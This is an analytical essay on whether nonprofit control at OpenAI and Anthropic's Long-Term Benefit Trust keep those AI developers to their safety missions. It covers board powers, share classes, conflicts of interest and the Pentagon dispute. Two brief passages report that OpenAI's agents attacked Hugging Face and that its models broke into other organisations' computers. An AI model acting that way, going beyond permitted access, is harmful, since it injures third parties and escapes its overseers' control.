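A better reason not to wait is that, by their own argument, reform will be harder in ten years than it is now if workers and taxpayers lose influence as institutions stop needing them. This is true however long reform takes. Pension funds and parliaments are still too slow to prevent an accident next year, so rules for developers have to come first. But a legislature can repeal those rules, and it will be more tempted to do so if most of its revenue comes from the companies the rules restrain.

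## Does nonprofit control hold? OpenAI since 2015

Until legislators pass stronger rules, much depends on whether a company's own structure can keep it to its mission. OpenAI is the longest-running test among the frontier developers, because a nonprofit has formally controlled it from the start. That control has come under pressure from OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, from staff who insisted on keeping their chief executive, and from investors who by September 2026 were discussing a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

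### A charity that needed investors

OpenAI began as a charity without shares, so nobody could take it over by buying them. Its registration papers (OpenAI, 2017) include the certificate it filed in Delaware in December 2015 as "a non-stock corporation". OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to enrich anyone. *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, stresses that building AGI was never the mission in itself.

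OpenAI's charitable form also meant that someone could go to court on the public's behalf. In Delaware, the state attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The public has no such representative in an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC).

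In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money. The nonprofit kept full control of the company's management. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap would have redirected money only if the company became extraordinarily profitable. Apart from its right to profits above the cap, the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

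The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could decide that nobody should sell it.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen give the sequence of events. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned as the company's president the same day. He said that only one senior manager, Mira Murati, had known of the dismissal in advance. Within a day, under pressure from investors and employees, the board reportedly wanted both men back, but on 19 November it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft announced on 20 November that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI lab there, and nearly all of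 OpenAI's staff threatened to join them. Two days later both men returned to their old jobs at OpenAI.

The board lost because the staff could leave and had somewhere to go, not because a court overruled it or shareholders outvoted it. The staff said in their letter that Microsoft had assured all of them of a position, which made their threat to resign much more credible than if they had faced unemployment. The board could have stood firm and kept legal control of a company with hardly any employees, while the same people did the same work at Microsoft without nonprofit control. This is worse than the choice in Weiss's model, where the steward can at least stop a harmful product by letting the company close.

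The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave the public a vague explanation and had apparently won over few managers beforehand, and the employees' letter attacked its competence. A board that had published its evidence and had a respected successor ready might have kept more of the staff, but employees would still have had Microsoft's offer and their shares to consider.

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, while the directors and several leading researchers who worried most about safety left. Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who remained at first, alongside Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman later regained a seat.

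### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business alone. The nonprofit would own part of it but have no more say over AI than any other minority shareholder, and would spend its money on health care, education and science.

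Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. OpenAI abandoned the separation in May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. It admitted no fault. In a letter to Bonta later that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". Both officials let a revised plan proceed in October 2025.

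The comparison below follows Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole company | A minority shareholder's vote | Choice of the company's directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9 to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
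| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The warrant entitles the nonprofit to an undisclosed number of further shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit gave up the caps on other owners' returns in exchange for its larger stake. Suppose the caps would have limited all other owners to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old terms and would receive $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms and would now receive $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds. The nonprofit is therefore better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse off if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

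The episode counts both for and against nonprofit control. A charity's legal form was hard to abandon because public officials could object on behalf of people with no ownership stake. But the nonprofit's board was legally in charge when OpenAI proposed to give up that control. If the attorneys general had not intervened, the nonprofit would probably only make grants today.

### What the Foundation can do now

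The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, holds two kinds of shares in the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Its common stock, a 26 per cent stake, is a claim on the company's value. A Class N share carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26 per cent and still choose the board, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

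The Foundation's common stock does, however, help protect the directors it chooses. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every common share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against a dismissal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares must support it. If the Foundation sold its stake, two-thirds would be enough, though the Foundation could still name the replacements.

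The conditions are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Jennings published a closely matching list. The most important one requires the company's own directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and says they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is much stricter than an ordinary PBC's balancing rule, at least on paper.

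The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors. It must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

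Several of these powers have unclear limits. Bracy notes that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". A September 2024 document sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it. The committee's remit clearly covers releases, but it might not cover a military contract or a lobbying campaign against a safety law. On matters outside it, the directors can weigh profit in the usual way.

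The memorandum also restrains the company more tightly than it restrains the Foundation's board. The board can give up the Class N share. It must tell California's attorney general in advance if it materially changes the safety committee's authority, and give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a new mission or a change of control. The memorandum gives him no veto over these decisions, but he would have three weeks to examine the change and, if he thought the directors were breaching their duty to the charity, sue them.

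OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI is even less protected. The company must publish the Charter, a requirement Delaware counted among the main concessions. But Not For Private Gain observes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

Dismissing Altman has become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports the analysis of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. Under bylaws from October 2025, two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must agree. The Foundation could avoid this rule by replacing those directors first, but that would require a majority vote of its own board, where most of the same people sit.

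### The same people on both boards

When the new structure began, the two boards were nearly identical, and Kolter was the only director who served on the Foundation's board alone. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors as largely deferring to Altman. The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board only.

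*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from a year after the agreement, counts two Foundation-only directors out of eleven and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The count supports this criticism, because the other nine directors owe duties to both the charity and the company it supervises, and they can outvote Kolter and Christiano on everything the full board decides, including who runs the company. OpenAI could have reduced the overlap further by also moving an existing director off the company's board.

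Christiano's appointment is still more than a formality. He specialised in safety before he joined, so he can question the company's researchers about details a banker might miss. Weiss's worry about incompetent stewards applies less to him than to most trustees. As a director he can also ask for information, and if he resigned in protest, it would attract a lot of attention.

Time and staff may limit the committee more than votes do. In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The committee's directors work part-time and supervise a company with thousands of employees. The company must lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the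 Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree. The Foundation could therefore largely fix a lack of staff itself.

Critics also object that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The wording that OpenAI (2026) used in June matches the purpose in the nonprofit's articles, so the change did not remove a legal duty. Fried told Gioino that he did not expect the change to make much difference, because the Foundation keeps its veto on safety. If enforced, the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions matters far more than the removal of "safely".

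### What came out in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, and on 18 May a federal jury ruled against him. The attorneys general could still enforce their own agreements after the verdict. The testimony was more useful than the verdict for judging the Foundation.

Kolter testified in court that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also held models back. He said he had met no pushback. This testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit influences what OpenAI releases. It weakens the claim of Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company.

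But the testimony leaves out how long the delays lasted, which models they affected and what they cost. The lack of pushback can mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for what managers were willing to give. A veto may influence a company even if no one uses it, because engineers who expect a refusal will fix a problem first, but outsiders would find that influence very hard to see.

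Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so he was not necessarily denying the Foundation's supervisory role. Still, his description is odd, given that a Foundation committee can stop any release.

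The trial also revealed directors' outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares at the time. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. His holdings in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI exceed $2 billion. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

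This weakens the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent, because the memorandum leaves the company's board to decide which outside interests could compromise a member's judgement. It does not prove that a director put his own money ahead of safety. Former directors also testified that Altman had misled them. A part-time board depends on management for most of its information, so a chief executive can avoid a veto by withholding some of it.

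A court may hold the Foundation liable for the company's conduct. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Bonta's office sued the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A suit over the Foundation directors' duties to the charity would deal more directly with their supervision of the company.

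### A charity with $167 billion at stake

The Foundation's wealth makes it an unusual overseer. It started 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of that year it was the largest charity in the United States, with an interest in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites a New York Times report of December 2026. About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, though it held its new stake for only the last two months. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

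This money could do a great deal of good, and the Foundation's chosen fields include curing diseases and protecting society against the dangers of AI. But nearly all of it depends on the value of the company the Foundation supervises. If delaying a model lowered the equity's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose $1.4 billion, more than the minimum it planned to give away in a year. The warrant adds to the problem because it pays only if the share price grows tenfold by a deadline. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

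The rule against considering stockholders' financial interests covers the Foundation too, since it is a stockholder. Yet a sincere director might reason that a profitable release would pay for medical research, which benefits humanity. She would then be letting the share price influence a safety decision while believing she was thinking only of the mission. Trustees with no personal financial stake can face this temptation when their charity has one. The Foundation could reduce the temptation by gradually selling its common stock, but this would make it easier for other shareholders to remove the directors.

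### The postponed stock listing

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock listing in June 2026 (AP, 2026). In late September Altman said the listing would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026). A listing would bring in many new shareholders and let employees sell their shares easily, so OpenAI is giving up real benefits by postponing it. He also in effect admitted that OpenAI could not yet make such decisions with enough confidence.

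The delay to the listing is weaker evidence of nonprofit control. Altman announced it, and if he can postpone a listing as chief executive, he can also revive it. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was not giving up the money it needed to grow. It also had commercial reasons to wait, because it was a poor time to sell shares to the public. On the day of Altman's statement, the New York Times reported that senior managers had dismissed internal safety warnings well before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026, but managers can order a pause without a nonprofit above them.

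Fried has the opposite worry to Weissman's. He believes the Foundation's directors have so much legal power that a future board could seriously harm investors, much as the 2023 board nearly did. Both could be right, because the Foundation has strong powers and a board that seems unlikely to use them against management. Fried also expects that if the structure lowers the price of a listing, OpenAI may go back to the attorneys general and ask them to change the agreement.

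On present evidence, the nonprofit still has legal control of OpenAI and has had some effect on releases. But its board has openly fought management only once, in 2023, and lost within five days. A second conflict would be much more informative than another year of compliance. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model well ahead of its rivals', and the company's risk thresholds permit its release, but Kolter's committee orders a six-month delay. Altman objects, and investors threaten to withdraw from a funding round. If the model stays unreleased and the committee keeps its members and powers, the Foundation is in control, but if the Foundation's board instead tells Bonta that it intends to narrow the committee's authority, management is in control.

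## Does an independent trust hold? Anthropic before and after its stock listing

The OpenAI Foundation holds a 26 per cent stake in the company it supervises. Anthropic's founders gave a similar power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the company's directors. But the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust's own share carries no right to profits, so the trust would lose no money if delaying a model cut the share price by a tenth.

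Anthropic completed its stock listing on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Before the sale, Reuters reporters expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic by far the most valuable public benefit corporation (PBC), according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. As part of the listing, the seven co-founders took a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes, so Anthropic now has two controlling groups.

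### The 2023 plan

Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the trust began with externalities. Only shareholders can elect, dismiss or sue a PBC's directors, so a director who ignores the public has little to fear. The trust would make most directors answerable to the trustees as well. Anthropic wanted the trustees for extreme cases, for example to make sure that managers had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before rushing them to market. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business.

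The trust received a special class of stock, Class T, which let it choose more directors as time passed and the company raised more money. It would choose a majority within four years. Anthropic said it was going slowly because a young company often works better with few people in charge, and because nobody had tried this design before.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before appointing a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Stock exchange rules normally require that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because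 the trust controls the board. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it means Amodei hears about a new trustee before the appointment.

Self-appointment protects a group's values from outsiders, but also stops them from correcting the group if it goes wrong. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

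### Why critics thought the trust was weak

The 2023 plan included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the lawyers who helped design the trust explain that the required supermajority grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful and the company learns how well the trust works.

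This is sensible for an experiment but awkward if the trust is meant to lock in the company's mission. Investors are most likely to want to override the trust when it blocks something very profitable, which is the situation the trust exists for. The early critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also drew attention to who can enforce the trust agreement. The designers gave an express right to do so to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These are largely the people the trustees are supposed to restrain. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

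Later critics found some reassurance in the company's charter. Under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a charter amendment changing the trust also needed the votes of at least 75 per cent of the directors, which meant four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, those four votes had to include at least two of the trust's directors. The same rule on today's board of seven would require six votes, including at least three of the trust's four directors.

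The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, read the version of Anthropic's charter in force shortly before the listing and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. He inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust could choose.

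A simpler weakness was that the trust did not always use its power. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him by 7 October. For about five months, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, although the trust had a right to a majority. The existing charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties.

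### Five classes of shares

The listing complicated the structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Other voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
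| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | None | Yes |

Shareholders elect three of the seven directors and decide resolutions by general vote. The trust elects the other four, though one of those seats needs additional approval, according to Zinner.

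The founders wanted Class F shares because their own stakes are modest. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the seven founders divided their holdings fairly evenly, so without Class F, public shareholders could eventually have outvoted them. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1 per cent.

Class N shares keep the large technology companies out of ordinary votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, before the banks' option to sell extra shares slightly diluted both. Neither can use those shares to elect a director. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become voting Class A shares, but all Class A shares together would still have only 49.9 per cent of the votes.

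### Who would win

If every outside shareholder wanted Anthropic to release a model that both the trust and the founders considered dangerous, the outsiders could not force its release. The trust and the founders between them elect all seven directors, and the founders can defeat any shareholder resolution.

A takeover would also fail. In Hart and Zingales's example, a bidder wins because each small shareholder sees that her own sale will hardly affect the result. At Anthropic, a bidder who bought every Class A share still could not elect a single director unless the founders cooperated or disagreed among themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it generally follows the Class A vote. A split among the seven founders could therefore let public shareholders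 decide three board seats. The same protection against takeovers would also keep the founders in place if they managed the company badly.

The listing did make it easier for outside shareholders to sue over a failure to balance interests. Previously they needed 2 per cent of the shares, worth over $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. Now $2 million worth is enough, or about 22,500 shares at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. A small foundation could buy that many and sue for neglect of the mission, but a hedge fund could just as easily do so for neglect of profits. In either case, the statute gives directors strong protection.

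A dispute between the trust and the founders is harder to predict. If Amodei wanted to release a model and the trustees wanted six more months of testing, they could not simply forbid the release. Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it does so mainly through its directors. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives those directors time to act.

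If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three directors. If some of them side with Amodei, the trustees can replace them. A board can also dismiss its chief executive, and the founders' 50.1 per cent does not let them remove directors the trust elected. The trust should therefore prevail at first, provided its directors learn about the danger in time.

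The founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026). Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reports from an academic paper that prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's. If Mowshowitz is right, an override now depends mainly on the people who work at the company. It would still take time, since Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

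This gives Anthropic's employees a legal way to revolt as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They could vote instead of resigning, which might save the company from a ruinous walkout. But the trust would then be powerless against a popular chief executive like the one who defeated OpenAI's board. The employees might be right to overrule trustees who had misunderstood a technical result, but they also own shares, so they would usually gain from an early release.

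### After the founders

Once most of the founders have left and Class F has ended, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile shareholder would then need more than one election to replace most of the board. If someone not committed to Anthropic's mission gained control of the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

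Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic in this later period, but he thinks it still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The appointments support this view. Of the five original trustees, two ran global health or development charities, one headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and one was interim head of a group that supports charitable projects. The fifth, Paul Christiano, was the only technical AI safety researcher, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The directors the trust has chosen include the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

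Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026. Narasimhan, a drug company's chief executive, knows a lot about holding back a product until trials are finished, and Liddell, a former official, knows how governments behave in a crisis. Neither background prepares someone to notice a flaw in an engineer's argument that a model is safe. In Weiss's terms, the trust removes much of the cost of conflict but may leave the cost of incompetence. It could reduce the latter by hiring its own technical staff or appointing a researcher to the board.

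The directors may also be less disinterested than the trustees who choose them. Companies often pay directors in shares to align them with investors, as Anthropic noted in 2023. In the study of buyouts, directors won higher prices for shareholders but almost no job protection for workers. If Anthropic's directors hold many shares, that study gives a reason to worry about them, even though the trustees hold none. Roberto Tallarita, who co-wrote the study, discussed Anthropic's filing with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

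### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed the structure to the people buying its shares. It calls its governance "novel" on the first page of the filing and covers it in a separate set of risk warnings. It also reminds buyers that it is a public benefit corporation, whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders describe themselves as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

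Companies have a legal motive to disclose anything that might later disappoint investors, so such warnings are weak evidence of how much profit Anthropic would give up. But they will make it harder for a shareholder who bought after reading them to claim that a costly delay broke the company's promises.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will limit the pace of development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has since decided to put off its next training run by at least six weeks, which suggests it may sometimes slow down without the rest of the industry.

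He sees competition as a more serious problem for the trust. He reads Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. No class of shares protects Anthropic from that pressure. Even if four independent directors wanted to slow down, they would have to consider whether a less careful company would get there first, and they might vote to continue.

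### Gifts and the public benefit fund

Anthropic also has a public benefit fund, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. These commitments could do a great deal of good, but they concern how money is used after it is earned. They do not require Anthropic to act more carefully when doing so would reduce its earnings.

Pledges to donate may weaken a founder's selfish motive to hurry. If she keeps a fifth of her shares' value, a $100 million rise gives her $20 million and gives $80 million to causes she presumably cares about. But a founder who believes her donations will save lives may want the share price to rise just as much as one who wants the money for herself. The OpenAI Foundation has the same difficulty. Anthropic's trustees don't, at least with Anthropic's own shares, and this is the best argument for keeping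 them separate from both the founders and the fund.

A shareholder can give shares away and still keep the votes attached to them. Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares held by two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### Suppliers who have no vote

Denying votes to suppliers removes only part of their power as superstakeholders, because Anthropic still needs their chips and money. Seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public sale, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts with Anthropic cover matters such as when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent.

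Some of this money also gives Anthropic a reason to grow quickly. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic might then lose some of the financing, as well as sales, if it held back a model. Broadcom offered up to $42 billion in notes to pay for chips. The 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, so a debt on these terms doubles in about eight years. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

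The listing makes an immediate threat less frightening. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the two share sales, enough to cover the roughly $70.7 billion due under its contracts in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and leave about $46 billion. In Weiss's model, the steward gives in because the company is about to run out of cash, and Anthropic is much further from that point.

The pressure returns over a longer period. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue at that rate. It made them because it expects to grow very fast. The trust could probably afford to pause for a month, but to stop for two years it would have to renegotiate with most of Anthropic's suppliers, and its directors would know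 this before they voted.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The mission had its most public test before the listing, under pressure from the US government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out a policy that AI suppliers must allow any lawful use. The Pentagon argued that the law, not a private company, should decide what the armed forces may do. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could make legal forms of surveillance far more intrusive than legislators had foreseen.

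Anthropic kept both limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. The United States had previously used that label only for companies it linked to foreign adversaries. The label could cut Anthropic off from military contractors as well as from the Pentagon. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

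Anthropic sued in March, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the measures on 26 March because she thought Anthropic was likely to prove that the government was punishing it for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic had so far regained access to much of the government but not to Pentagon contracts. The danger remained in October, when *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) covered the listing documents.

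The lost contract was worth $200 million, just over 1 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone. The supply chain label was a much greater threat, and nobody at Anthropic could have known in February how the courts would rule. The refusal is therefore good evidence that its leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle, but weaker evidence that they will accept a lasting loss, because investors valued the company at $965 billion three months later. Standing up to the government may also have won Anthropic customers and recruits.

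We can learn much less about the trust from this episode. Amodei announced and defended the refusal, and the trustees did not have to overrule anyone. A founder with the same views and no trust above him could have done the same. If the government had gone further, for instance by using emergency powers to demand the models, Anthropic's share classes would not have protected it, because they determine who chooses the directors, and a government can give orders to directors whoever chose them.

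The dispute was also a setback for supporters of the race to the top. When Anthropic held firm, the customer turned to a rival, OpenAI, which accepted the principle of lawful use that Anthropic had rejected, though OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Keeping every supplier's models out of a particular use takes a law or an agreement among suppliers, because a single company can withhold only its own.

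### A disagreement that would test the trust

So far the trustees and the founders have had no known public conflict. This may be because they agree, as one would expect given that the founders helped choose the first trustees, who chose the next ones. The trust would be tested if its four directors voted to delay a model that Amodei wanted to release while a competitor was about to overtake Anthropic. He could accept the delay, or he and the other founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. If the employees refused, that would show that the trust can restrain the founders as well as the investors.

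Outsiders might never learn about a delay that everyone accepted quietly, but they would probably learn about a serious quarrel, because a listed American company must report within four business days when a director resigns or loses a seat. One of the trust's five places was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and the choice of who fills it will be an earlier, smaller sign of the trust's independence. The trustees can choose another experienced executive or someone who could tell them, without relying on the founders, whether a model is safe to release.

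## Do companies with a public mission keep their safety promises better than others?

A structure meant to protect a company's mission is useful only if it changes how the company behaves. The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compares the business structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, a public-interest AI research group. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. The other two are public benefit corporations (PBCs), each with a nonprofit or a trust to guard its mission. All three say they want to benefit humanity, so any difference in conduct might come from their structures.

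Lévesque concludes that all three companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", and she blames the cost of AI. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In a summary of the report, *Coming Soon* (2026), she expects stock listings to weaken the mission further, though they also give activists new tools as shareholders and under securities law.

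Three companies are too few to separate the effect of structure from other differences, such as age, size and founders. OpenAI's history is more useful because the same company has had three structures. But its need for money grew throughout and was the reason its structure changed. "Any tensions" also goes too far, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though this put billions in revenue at risk.

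A company's structure could matter a lot even if every company usually chose profit over safety. Suppose an ordinary company chose profit in nine out of ten conflicts between the two, and a mission-led company did so in six. Both would look profit-driven, but the structure would have changed three decisions in ten. Finding such a difference requires counting how often each kind of company chooses profit.

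### What the scorecards measure

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. A company got a point for each criterion that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple 13, and the average was 53.

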